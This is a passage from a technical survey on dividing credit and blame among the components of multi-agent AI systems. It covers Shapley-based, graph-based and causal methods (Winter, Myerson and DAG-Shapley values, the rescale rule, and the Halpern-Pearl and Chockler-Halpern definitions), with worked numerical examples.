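A different method, also called "nested", first divides the total among the teams, then treats each team's share as the amount to divide in a new game among that team's members. The new game can have its own value function. For example, a company might judge its teams by how many tasks the whole system solves, but the tools inside the search team by how many relevant documents they find.

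This lets engineers test a team's tools without rerunning the entire system, and it lets a vendor divide its own share without showing anyone else its product. But the shares at the lower level no longer measure contributions to the final output. Suppose that the search team has a budget of 1/2, that B2 finds eight relevant documents and that the pair r and s finds two others. If we divide the budget in proportion to the documents found, B2 gets 0.4 and the pair gets 0.1. But if either set of documents is enough for the planner to answer, Winter's value gives B2 and the pair 1/4 each.

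Scaling the lower game to fit its budget can also produce absurd results. If one tool scores +5 and another −4, their total is 1. Scaling to a budget of 1/2 gives them shares of +2.5 and −2, both larger in magnitude than the value of the whole output, which is 1.

We can also calculate Winter's value as a chain of games if each subset of a team is worth what it would get in the whole team's place, as in the Owen value's second game. A local score that is proportional to this worth gives the same shares as Winter's value, but the number of documents found usually won't be proportional to it.

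Besner also studies a chain that keeps the original value function but, when only part of a team is present, counts only what those members achieve without outsiders. With one layer of groups, this is Kamijo's two-step Shapley value. If r, s and B2 form one group, each gets 1/6, because no search tool achieves anything without the planner. If r and s form an inner group, the chain gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the same shares as Winter's value.

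That agreement is a coincidence. Suppose the pair finds the answer only half the time, while B2 always finds it. Winter's value rises to 3/8 for B2 and falls to 1/16 each for r and s. The chain still gives 1/4 to B2 and 1/8 each to r and s, because none of its games combines the planner with just one of the search tools. The chain also violates balanced contributions, because removing the pair would raise B2's share by 1/4, but removing B2 would not change the pair's total.

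One of Besner's theorems implies that the two rules always agree if groups interact only as complete units with other groups under the same parent, so that every coalition with a nonzero dividend consists of whole groups that share a parent. Composite systems rarely meet this condition, since a planner often works with one particular tool inside another team.

Like the two-step value, the chain can give credit to components that do nothing. Besner divides 40 units among nine players in a two-layer hierarchy, where player 4 never changes the value of any coalition. Winter's value gives player 4 nothing, but the chain gives it 3.375. Player 3, its partner in the smallest group, gets 7.25 under Winter's value and 4.375 under the chain. A compromise that accounts for outsiders only one level up still gives player 4 a share of 1.625.

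People who agree on the hierarchy can still disagree a lot about the shares. Alonso-Meijide, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *On egalitarian values for cooperative games with level structures*, consider five homeowners in two buildings who pay €216 a month for a shared garage. Two of them live on the same floor. If the owners divide the bill equally at every level, first by building, then by floor and then by home, these two neighbors pay €27 each and everyone else pays €54. The owners could instead start from what each would pay to use the garage alone, then divide the savings from sharing it using the same hierarchy. The neighbors then pay €72.25 each and the others at most €26.50, because the neighbors have to split their floor's part of the savings.

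### Fewer coalitions to measure

Besner proves that no method can calculate the exact Shapley value for every game without using the values of exponentially many coalitions. A hierarchy reduces the number needed for Winter's value, as grouping does for the Owen value. If every group has between two and d subgroups, the time to compute Winter's value for all n components grows no faster than n^d log n. For Besner's chain, with d fixed, the time grows no faster than n log n.

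For example, 16 agents can form 65,535 nonempty coalitions. If the agents are grouped into pairs, the pairs into fours and the fours into eights, Winter's value requires 171 of these coalitions and the chain requires only 31. The savings depend on keeping every group small, so there are none when an orchestrator has 15 workers directly under it. There are also none in the four-component example, because every coalition still occurs in some permitted order.

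### Explaining changes in bank forecasts

US banks forecast their credit losses for the Federal Reserve's review of their capital and for their own accounts. Between one forecast and the next, the loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models, the business assumptions and the managers' adjustments may all change. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, Mei and Lin (2026) consider how to divide the difference between two forecasts among these changes. A coalition is a hybrid run that takes some inputs from the new forecast and the rest from the old one, so an "absent" input keeps its old version.

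Analysts usually replace the predicted inputs with actual values one at a time in a fixed order, but the attribution then depends on the order. A companion paper, Mei and Lin's *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), shows this with an example. A model predicts a price of $2 and 16 sales, for revenue of $32, but the actual price is $1 and there are 10 sales, for revenue of $10. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the $22 gap to price and $6 to volume. Correcting the volume first attributes $10 to price and $12 to volume. The Shapley value averages the two results, attributing $13 to price and $9 to volume.

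For larger systems, Mei and Lin propose nesting the inputs. They suggest dividing the models into five kinds, such as default-probability and prepayment models, and the economic scenario into four parts. If the other three groups stay whole, there are 12 inputs. An exact Shapley calculation then takes 4,094 hybrid runs in addition to the two original forecasts, while the nested version takes at most 734. The nested version needs fewer runs because it uses a different rule, and Mei and Lin stress that it is not a faster way to calculate the same shares. The bank therefore has to justify the groups.

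Every hybrid must also be able to run and make economic sense. A new model may need data fields that the old portfolio file lacks, and a manager's adjustment may be valid only for the scenario it was written for. Mei and Lin recommend merging such inputs into one player or using a hierarchy that reflects the dependence. A hierarchy alone may not be enough, because if the adjustment and its scenario form a group of two, half of the permitted orders still introduce the new adjustment while the old scenario is in place. Merging the two avoids the invalid run but gives them only a joint share.

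The same problem would arise when comparing two versions of an AI system if, for instance, the new planner wrote tool calls in a format the old tools could not read. Scoring that combination as a failure would blame one component for an incompatibility between the versions. Mei and Lin describe their nested method but don't apply it to real forecasts, so it isn't clear how often banks would have to merge inputs.

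### Training a planner and its workers

Hierarchical credit can also serve as a training signal. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner that gives subtasks to workers with search and coding tools. A single model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, plays every role with different prompts. It attempts each training question eight times, and training reinforces the behavior that earned more reward than in the other attempts. An agent's reward depends on whether the final answer was right, whether its tool calls were valid, and how much credit it gets for the result:

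credit(worker m) = R(full run) − R(run with m masked)

credit(planner) = λ × average over all workers of max(credit(m), 0)

R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and λ is a constant. Masking hides a worker's contribution from the planner, which then answers without it.

SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, but its formula for workers is leave-one-out. It would therefore give zero credit to all three search components in the four-component example. The planner would then get zero too, although nothing works without it. The planner also loses no credit for assigning a subtask that did harm, because its average counts negative credits as zero.

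Training with these credits improved the results. The table compares SHARP with a single agent trained by reinforcement learning and with MATPO, which trains a planner and workers but gives them all the same reward for the final answer. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Single agent | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 45.93 | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 27.97 | 31.65 | 33.70 |
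| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 30.20 | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 27.89 | 30.81 | 32.56 |

*Who Deserves the Reward?* reports relative gains of 23.66% over the average score of single-agent methods and 14.05% over the average of multi-agent ones. Some of these methods were untrained. The relative gain over MATPO, the strongest of them, is 5.7%. The difference is largest on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. MuSiQue is also the only benchmark that supplied training data. There is hardly any difference on FRAMES.

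On MuSiQue, crediting only the planner raised the score from 47.00 to 47.60, and crediting only the workers raised it to 48.00. Crediting both raised it to 50.76, so most of the gain came from the interaction between the two kinds of credit. But the test has only 200 questions, so a gain of 0.6 points is about one question. Calculating the credits nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

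A worker with negative credit counts as harmful, but that judgment depends entirely on the benchmark's answer key. *Who Deserves the Reward?* gives an example of a supposedly harmful worker where the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly found that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties did not exist yet, and the system answered accordingly. With the worker masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican".

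SHARP reduced the proportion of harmful calls to workers from 5.5% to 4.4% and raised the proportion of useful ones from 11.0% to 13.0%. The remaining 83% or so had no effect on whether the answer was right. Some of these calls may have wasted tokens, while others may have returned the same facts as another worker's call. Masking one worker at a time cannot distinguish the two.

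## Following attribution along a pipeline or graph

To measure a worker's credit, SHARP has to rerun the planner without that worker's messages. If the stages of a system exchange numbers, an analyst can assign credit with less computation by dividing the final output among the inputs of the last stage, then dividing each input's share among the inputs of the stage that produced it, and so on back to the raw data.

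Chen and colleagues call their version of this the generalized rescale rule. They designed it partly for systems whose models belong to different companies. For example, a bank's loan model may use a credit score that another company calculates with its own secret model.

### Passing shares backwards

The rule compares the case to be explained with a baseline case, such as another applicant, and runs every stage on both. An ordinary explanation method such as SHAP divides the difference between the two final outputs among the inputs of the last stage. Some of those inputs are outputs of an earlier stage. Write s(o) for the share that such an output o received, Δ(o) for the difference between its values in the two cases, and c(j, o) for the part of that difference that comes from input j of the earlier stage. The share of input j is

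s(j) = Σ s(o) × c(j, o) / Δ(o)

where the sum runs over all outputs of the earlier stage. The fraction is the proportion of the change in o that came from j, and j gets that proportion of o's share. If Δ(o) is 0, the rule sets the fraction to 0. Chen and colleagues repeat the calculation for many baseline cases and average the results.

Suppose an applicant's credit score is 30 points above the baseline applicant's. Regular payments raised it by 50 points and a new debt lowered it by 20. The bank's model adds 0.01 to the estimated probability of repayment for each point and 0.10 for the applicant's higher income. The estimate is therefore 0.40 above the baseline, and the bank attributes 0.30 of that to the score and 0.10 to income. The credit company multiplies the 0.30 by 50/30 for the payments and by −20/30 for the debt, which gives +0.50 and −0.20. With the 0.10 for income, the shares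 still add up to 0.40.

The shares add up to the same total at every stage. The parts of a change sum to the whole change, so the fractions for any one output sum to 1, and passing a share back only divides it. Setting the fraction to 0 when Δ(o) is 0 does not change the total, because o then equals its baseline value and already has a share of 0 as an input to the next stage.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the rule gives exact Shapley values when every stage is linear. In a linear stage, an input's share of a change is its coefficient times its own change. The share s(o) therefore contains Δ(o) as a factor, which cancels the Δ(o) in the denominator and leaves the product of the coefficients along the path times the change in the raw input. This is the Shapley value, because a chain of linear models is itself a linear model with that product as its coefficient. The first stage can be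 nonlinear if its own explanation is exact, since a linear later stage (such as an ensemble's weighted average) only rescales and adds the first stage's outputs.

The cancellation fails if Δ(o) is exactly 0. If the debt had lowered the score by 50 points, it would have offset the payments, and the rule would give both a share of 0 instead of +0.50 and −0.50. A nonlinear later stage causes more common errors. Suppose the bank ignores small differences and adds 0.30 only if the score is at least 25 points above the baseline:

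| Situation | Payments, rescale rule | Debt, rescale rule | Payments, exact | Debt, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per point | +0.50 | −0.20 | +0.50 | −0.20 |
| 0.01 per point, debt costs 50 points | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.30 above a threshold of 25 points | +0.50 | −0.20 | +0.30 | 0 |

In the last row, the debt doesn't change the bank's estimate, with or without the payments, so it is a null player. The rule still gives it −0.20, because it treats everything behind the score as one block and divides the block's effect in proportion. A variant that needs more computation uses two blocks, one for inputs that raise the score and one for those that lower it. This variant would give the exact answer here, but the bank would have to run its model on scores that no applicant has.

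Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two systems computing the same function can get different shares. If the bank bought the credit company and merged the two models into one, an exact explanation of the merged model would give the debt a share of 0, although no applicant's result would have changed.

### A loan decision with three models

Chen and colleagues tested the method on real applications for home equity credit, predicting whether each applicant would repay within two years. They split the 22 inputs among three simulated institutions. One company's "fraud" model used three inputs, another's "credit" model used nine, and the bank's model used those two models' scores and the remaining inputs. The bank calculates how much each score contributed to a prediction and sends that share to the company that produced the score. The company divides the share among its own inputs and sends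 the result back. No institution has to reveal its model, but all three must use the same baseline applicants.

Explaining the bank's model alone showed that the two scores were very important, but an applicant would learn little from that. Passing the scores' shares of the attribution back to their own inputs showed that the fraud score depended heavily on how long ago the applicant had opened their oldest account, and the credit score on the number of months since a recent missed payment. Oddly, a low number of months counted in the applicant's favor, probably because the data set uses a negative number for applicants who have never missed a payment.

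To check the shares, Chen and colleagues replaced the five most important inputs with baseline values and measured how much the prediction changed. The rescale rule did about as well as the best methods that estimate Shapley values by running the whole pipeline many times, and it was several orders of magnitude faster. They still suggest exact methods or models simple enough to understand directly for high-stakes decisions. Lending is a high-stakes decision, but exact methods need access to all three models, which the companies refuse to give.

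The shares assigned to intermediate outputs can also show how components work together. In another test, five neural networks each estimated a person's risk of death, and another model combined the estimates. A linear combiner relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. When the combiner was a set of decision trees, a high estimate from one of those two networks lowered the final estimate. Attributing the result only to the person's data would not have shown this.

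But these shares do not measure a component's quality. A fraud model that gave every applicant the same score would always get a share of 0, no matter how much a working model would improve the bank's decisions.

### When the stages exchange text

The rescale rule has to subtract one output from another and divide by the difference, but we cannot subtract one text from another, such as two sets of instructions from a planner to a coder. Embeddings would turn both texts into numbers, but the coder responds to the words, and adding "not" to a sentence may barely change its embedding while reversing what the coder does.

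When stages exchange messages rather than numbers, the owner of each stage can no longer explain it separately and pass a share of the attribution to the next company. Instead, someone has to alter a message and rerun the later stages. The later models' outputs may then change for reasons unrelated to the alteration. Their responses to the altered message also affect the result, and causal methods try to separate these effects from the message's direct effect.

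*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes SLIC, a method that needs only one transcript. A language model traces each point that earned credit in the final answer back through the earlier messages. SLIC then lists the smallest sets of agents whose work was enough to produce that point, and calculates Shapley values for a game in which any one of those sets produces it. Suppose agent B supplies some evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E uses B's original in the answer. From the trace, either {B, E} or {B, C, E} may appear to be enough. SLIC drops the larger set, so B and E get 1/2 each and C gets 0.

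On 50 medical questions, SLIC's ranking of three agents had a Kendall correlation of 0.81 with the exact Shapley ranking (1 means identical order), compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out. SLIC used a seventh as many model calls as the exact calculation. But the three agents worked independently, so the test did not involve stages that build on each other's text.

A second test used four workflows with more varied roles and compared SLIC's shares with the damage done by inserting false statements into each agent's work. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for medium and strong insertions and 0.61 for weak ones. Some agents contributed little content but could ruin the answer when corrupted. SLIC's shares could therefore help trace where an answer came from, but they are a poor guide to which agent most needs protection. They also depend on a language model's judgment of what came from where,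 and the SLIC researchers do not claim that only one trace is correct.

### Coalitions that the workflow can run

If reruns are unavoidable, the workflow can at least reduce their number. HiveMind, the stock-trading system with three analysts, three outlook agents and a trader, uses an algorithm called DAG-Shapley. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of one-way links without loops. Xia and colleagues calculate the shares as follows:

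1. Keep only the 49 coalitions that connect an analyst to the trader, and give the other 79 a value of zero.
2. Go through the layers in order and list the different combinations of earlier agents that can supply each layer.
3. Run each agent once for each combination, store its output, and reuse it in every coalition where the same combination occurs.
4. Calculate each coalition's Sharpe ratio from the trader's decisions and apply the ordinary Shapley formula.

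The three analysts need one call each. Each of the three outlook agents then runs once for each of the seven nonempty groups of analysts, which adds 21 calls. The trader runs once for each of the 49 workable coalitions, bringing the total to 73 calls. Running every member again in each of those 49 coalitions would take 217 calls, so reusing outputs reduces the number of calls by about two thirds. Doing the same for all 128 coalitions would take 448 calls, but that count includes teams without a trader, which could not run.

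Reuse is exact only if an agent always gives the same output for the same input. Xia and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, but this does not guarantee identical replies from every provider. The algorithm also excludes loops, such as a tester that sends code back to the agent that wrote it.

Over two quarters, rewriting the prompt of the agent with the lowest share produced higher returns than fixed prompts for all four stocks tested. The smallest gain was for Apple in late 2024, from 27.1% to 27.6%. The largest was for Nvidia in early 2025, where the loss shrank from 41.7% to 21.8%, although holding the stock would have lost 20.7%. Xia and colleagues did not compare this with rewriting the prompt of a randomly chosen agent, so the returns do not establish that the agent with the lowest share was the right one to choose. Lu and colleagues found that,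 on other tasks, choosing the agent with the lowest share did worse than ranking agents by the effect of a better prompt.

The exclusions also affect the shares. If all 49 workable coalitions perform equally well, each with a value of 1, the trader gets 9/14 of the credit, or about 64%, and each of the other six agents gets about 6%. These numbers depend only on the workflow diagram. In a strict chain, where every stage needs the one before, only the full team can run, so every stage gets an equal share regardless of how well it works.

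### The Myerson value

The game theorist Roger Myerson proposed another way to include a network in 1977. He did not give a disconnected coalition a value of zero. Instead, it splits into connected pieces, and each piece keeps what it can achieve alone:

v_g(S) = Σ v(C)

Here g is the graph of links between components, and the sum runs over the connected pieces C of coalition S. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this new game. It is the only rule that divides the value of each connected part of the graph among that part's members and is fair, in the sense that removing a link changes the shares of the two components it joined by the same amount.

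Suppose two workers can solve a task by combining their findings, and an orchestrator only passes messages between them. If all three can communicate directly, every coalition is connected, so the Myerson value equals the Shapley value. Each worker gets 1/2 and the orchestrator gets 0. In a star, where the workers can communicate only through the orchestrator, the two workers are disconnected without it, so their coalition has value 0. The task then needs all three, and each gets 1/3.

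*Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives a shortcut for networks without loops: what each pair of players produces is split equally among everyone on the path between them, including the pair. If every pair of workers in a star produces one unit, the orchestrator gets a third of the total for its position, however many workers there are.

For many AI teams, however, the star graph does not change the attribution. If the workers achieve nothing without the orchestrator, separating them from each other does not lower their combined value, so the Myerson and Shapley values agree. For example, the planner A and its two interchangeable search tools, B1 and B2, keep their shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

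Lu and colleagues use a star for centralized teams and a complete graph for the other three team forms, so the Myerson value can differ from the Shapley value only in centralized teams. They also apply the graph to the changed agents, whereas Myerson applied it to the agents present, and this alters the result. Deleting both search tools stops the output, but the tools are not linked to each other, so the formula adds the effects of deleting each one separately, which are both 0. The planner's share becomes −1 and each tool's becomes 0, which are the leave-one-out scores with the sign reversed. Lu and colleagues' version may suit changes that interact only through direct links, but it can miss redundancy between workers when the change is deletion.

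The graph in both versions has no arrows, so it does not record which component came first. Game theorists have extended the Myerson value to directed links, but even the correct order does not determine which stage to blame when one fails to catch another's error.

### An error that a checker missed

Suppose a writer model puts a false claim in a report, a checker approves it and the system publishes it. If a component is absent from a coalition, a reference component replaces it. The reference writer does not make this error, and the reference checker catches 80% of such errors. The value of a coalition is the probability that the system publishes the false claim. It is 1 with the actual writer and checker, 0.2 with the actual writer and the reference checker, and 0 with the reference writer and either checker.

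| Rule | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.8 |
| Shapley or Myerson value | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fixed order, writer joins first | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fixed order, checker joins first | 1 | 0 |
| DAG-Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rescale rule, if the stages exchanged numbers | 1 | 0 |

Assigning blame in workflow order puts most of it on the checker, because the reference checker would probably have stopped the writer's error. The opposite order puts all the blame on the writer, because the checker's lapse does no harm until the writer makes a mistake. The Shapley value averages the two orders. DAG-Shapley splits the blame equally because neither stage can produce a report without the other, and it would do so even if the checker had been excellent but unlucky.

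The rescale rule never attributes any of the change in the output to the checker. It treats each stage as a fixed function and divides the change among the inputs, so a stage that should have behaved differently gets no share. An auditor who wants to assess the checker has to treat its behavior as variable.

The auditor must also decide how good the reference checker should be. If it catches a proportion p of such errors, the Shapley value assigns p/2 of the blame to the actual checker and 1 − p/2 to the writer, so they share the blame equally if the reference checker is perfect. If no available checker could have caught the error, p is 0, and every rule in the table except DAG-Shapley puts all the blame on the writer.

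## Causal attribution of a single outcome

The reference checker in the last example catches 80% of errors like the false claim that the system published. An auditor investigating that report wants to know whether the checker would have caught that particular claim. The answer is yes or no, and the auditor can use the 80% only as a degree of confidence that it is yes. Answering such a question requires a model of how the outcome came about, so that we can change one event and keep everything else about the case the same.

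### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations that say how each variable gets its value from other variables and from noise. Noise here means everything that the model leaves unexplained. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, use the example of a car with three agents: a human driver, a driving assistant and an obstacle detector. In words, the equations are:

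signal = obstacle ahead

driver continues = no obstacle ahead, or driver distracted

assistant continues = driver continues, and no signal

collision = obstacle ahead, and driver continues, and assistant continues

The noise determines whether there is an obstacle and whether the driver is distracted, and those two facts determine everything else. If both are true, the detector signals, the assistant brakes and the car stops in time.

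An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. To find out what would have happened with the detector switched off, we set the signal to "none", keep the same obstacle and the same distracted driver, and solve the equations again. In this solution, the assistant continues and the car crashes. The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between an outcome calculated this way and the actual one.

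An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The detector's signal and the assistant's braking are both but-for causes of the safe stop.

### Assumptions about noise

In the car example, an investigator can look up the noise. A language model's noise is the random draw that picks each token, and usually nobody records it. The model's probabilities alone do not determine what would have happened.

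Suppose a model answers "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" with probability 0.4, and this time it answered A. With a different prompt, the probability of A would have been 0.7. Would the model still have answered A? That depends on how it turns a random number u, between 0 and 1, into an answer:

| Mechanism | Probability that the answer would still have been A |
|---|---|
| A if u is below 0.6 with the old prompt, or below 0.7 with the new one | 1 |
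| A fresh u for each prompt | 0.7 |
| A if u is below 0.6 with the old prompt, or above 0.3 with the new one | 0.5 |

With either prompt, all three mechanisms produce A exactly as often as the model does, so no number of ordinary runs can distinguish them. Giving a single answer therefore requires assuming a mechanism.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, solve this by choosing the mechanism themselves. Their sampler picks the token t with the highest value of

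log p(t) + u(t)

where p(t) is the token's probability and u(t) is a random number drawn separately for each token from a Gumbel distribution. This distribution makes every token occur with exactly its probability p(t). The mechanism also has a property called counterfactual stability: a different token can replace the original one only if the change raised its probability by a larger factor. In the example, A became more likely and B less likely, so the answer would certainly still have been A.

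The sampler also stores the state of its random number generator, so it can repeat the same draws after someone edits the text. In an illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model says its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue with new draws, it may thank the user for asking. With the original draws, it adds that purple is the color of lavender.

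Counterfactual stability is a reasonable convention. It holds for a system if the developer built in a sampler that satisfies it, but an investigator who applies it to somebody else's system is guessing that it holds there.

### Actual causes

The but-for test fails when an outcome has a backup cause. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, uses an example from the philosophical literature in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without her throw, so her throw was not a cause under the but-for test. Likewise, a search tool would not count as a cause of an outcome if a backup tool would have produced the same outcome.

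Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. Roughly, an event is a cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome depends on the event under some contingency, meaning that certain other variables have values that we choose. With the event in place, the outcome must still occur under that contingency, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to what they actually were.
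3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered only because of Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails the second condition, although the same reasoning seems to make it a cause under the contingency that Suzy does not throw. His rock never hit the bottle, so if we remove Suzy's throw and reset "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value, the bottle stays whole. This test rules out Billy's throw only if the model has a variable for whose rock hits. If the model records only the throws, both count as causes, so the result depends on how much detail the modeler includes.

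Halpern later proposed a modified definition, in which a contingency may only hold variables at their actual values. Under this definition, if an outcome has several sufficient causes, they count jointly as a cause. Suppose the driver in the car example was paying attention and braked too. No single change would then have led to a collision. One cause of the safe stop is the driver's braking together with the assistant's, and the other is the driver's braking together with the detector's signal.

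Kerkhove and colleagues use the modified definition to prove that a group's actions are a cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided everyone else acts as the equations prescribe. This condition matters for AI systems because other components may respond to a change in the group's actions in ways that the equations do not capture.

### Degrees of responsibility

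Causation in this sense is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of responsibility,

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the component decisive. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose eleven people vote and one candidate wins 11–0. No single vote made a difference. If five others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the actual result was 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so k = 0 and each has degree 1.

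The degrees need not sum to one. They add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. For comparison, we can also calculate Shapley values with the winning voters as the players, where an absent player votes the other way:

| Result | Degree of responsibility, each winning voter | Sum of degrees | Shapley value, each winning voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
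| 1–0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100–99 | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |

The last two rows show a weakness that Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. A lone voter and each of a hundred voters get degree 1, although each of the hundred might reasonably object that they did not decide the election alone. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and mention that Halpern was working on a version that uses the Shapley value.

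In the system with a planner A and two interchangeable search tools, B1 and B2, the output depends on A whatever else happens, so A has degree 1. The tools' degrees depend on how the planner used them. If it queried both at once and either result was enough, each tool has degree 1/2, because the output depends on it only once we remove the other. If the planner called B2 only when B1 failed, and B1 worked, then B1 preempted B2 as Suzy's throw preempted Billy's.

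| Rule | A | B1 | B2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility, both tools queried | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Degree of responsibility, B2 as unused backup | 1 | 1 or 1/2 | 0 | 2 or 3/2 |

In the last row, B2 was silent, so we could allow a contingency in which it stays silent even when B1 fails. B1 then has degree 1, but this contingency contradicts the assumption that the backup works. If we exclude such contingencies, we have to remove B2 as well, and B1's degree is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern leave this choice to the modeler.

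Leave-one-out and the Shapley value each give the same scores in both cases because they use only the values of the coalitions, which do not show which tool supplied the result. This omission is serious for an auditor tracing a leaked password.

The degree also depends differently on how an auditor lists the components. If B1 consists of two parts that are useless without each other, each part gets 1/2 when the planner queries both tools, while A and B2 keep their degrees. Interchangeable tools still dilute one another's responsibility, so nine of them would get 1/9 each, but the planner stays at 1. In the PocketOS case, any one of four changes would probably have saved the database, so all four components have degree 1. This describes the case well but provides no way to divide the cost of the damage.

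Engineers may find the degree most useful as a measure of fault tolerance. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. If no component has a degree above 1/3, the outcome would have survived any two simultaneous failures. Every component's degree has to be low, because a planner with nine interchangeable tools is still a single point of failure even though each tool has a low degree.

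Chockler and Halpern also propose weights for contributions of unequal size. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and either load alone would have made it collapse. The weighted degrees are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1/2 each. (Their own porch can bear 999 pounds, which spoils the example. Each load is then decisive, so both people have degree 1, with or without weights.)

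Finding the smallest number of changes is hard in large systems. Even if every variable has only two possible values, deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

### Blame depends on what an agent knew

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as an average over the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted:

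blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs we use to calculate it. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Based on the doctor's own beliefs, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer may argue that any doctor should have known the risk and checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make the degree of blame high. The formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use, so it leaves open, for example, how much Crane is to blame for storing PocketOS's token.

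Blame can also be calculated from what an investigator believes after the event. In one case Chockler and Halpern discuss, Joe sprays insecticide on his field, which raises his neighbor Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Glenn catches a cold that costs him $300. Of every 30 people who would catch a cold after the spraying, 20 would have caught one anyway, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3. This suggests he owes $100.

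This calculation assumes that spraying never prevents a cold. If it prevented some, it would have to cause more than 10 of the 30, and Joe's blame could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. The same applies if a new planner raises a system's failure rate from 20% to 30%. New models usually fix some old failures and introduce others, so the probability that a given failure would not have happened with the old planner is at least 1/3 and may be much higher.

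Courts do not always divide damages by degree of responsibility. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same time, each thrower's degree is 1/2. But under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

### Agents that react to one another

In an agent team, each action changes what the other agents see and do. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that the standard definitions of actual causality can then give strange results. The processes in the title model several agents that act over time, each seeing only part of the situation.

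Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity, and would have done so at the second if the water had still been clean. To save the victim, we have to prevent poisoning at both opportunities. Under the but-for test, the cause of death is therefore poisoning the water the first time together with not poisoning it the second time.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this problem but has another. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But if the antidote had been in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water.

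Triantafyllou and colleagues start with a minimal set of actions that, if changed together, would have altered the outcome. They count an action as part of the cause only if the agent who took it would have had the same information in the altered case. Any other action in the set is a contingency. By this definition, the cause of death is the first poisoning in one story and the assassin's choice of the wine in the other.

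They first adapt Chockler and Halpern's rule so that an agent's degree of responsibility is the number of its actions in the cause, divided by the number of all actions in the cause and the contingency. An assassin who would have tried only once has degree 1, but one who would have tried again has degree 1/2, so being more determined reduces responsibility. An AI agent that would have retried a blocked deletion would also get a lower degree. They therefore leave an agent's own contingency actions out of the denominator, which makes both assassins fully responsible. This follows the idea behind performance monotonicity, an axiom from their earlier work on blame. They also average the degree over all the causes of the outcome, using weights that the analyst chooses. A cause in which the agent takes no part counts as zero, so an agent involved in more of the causes tends to get a higher degree.

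The researchers tested the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. They analyzed games that a team of two agents failed to win against two opponents. In the version where the agents take 12 actions in total, the but-for test misclassified at least three actions in most games, by the researchers' criterion, and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition misclassified at least two. The largest combined change in the two agents' degrees of responsibility from correcting these errors ranged from 0.50 to 1.12, depending on the rule for responsibility.

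An agent's responsibility also depends on the weights. One drawn game with only five rounds had 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative action and a contingency. One agent had more responsibility if each cause counted once, and the other had more if every combination counted. The calculations required complete knowledge of the noise and of every agent's policy, and an exhaustive search through the alternative actions.

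### Decomposing a counterfactual effect

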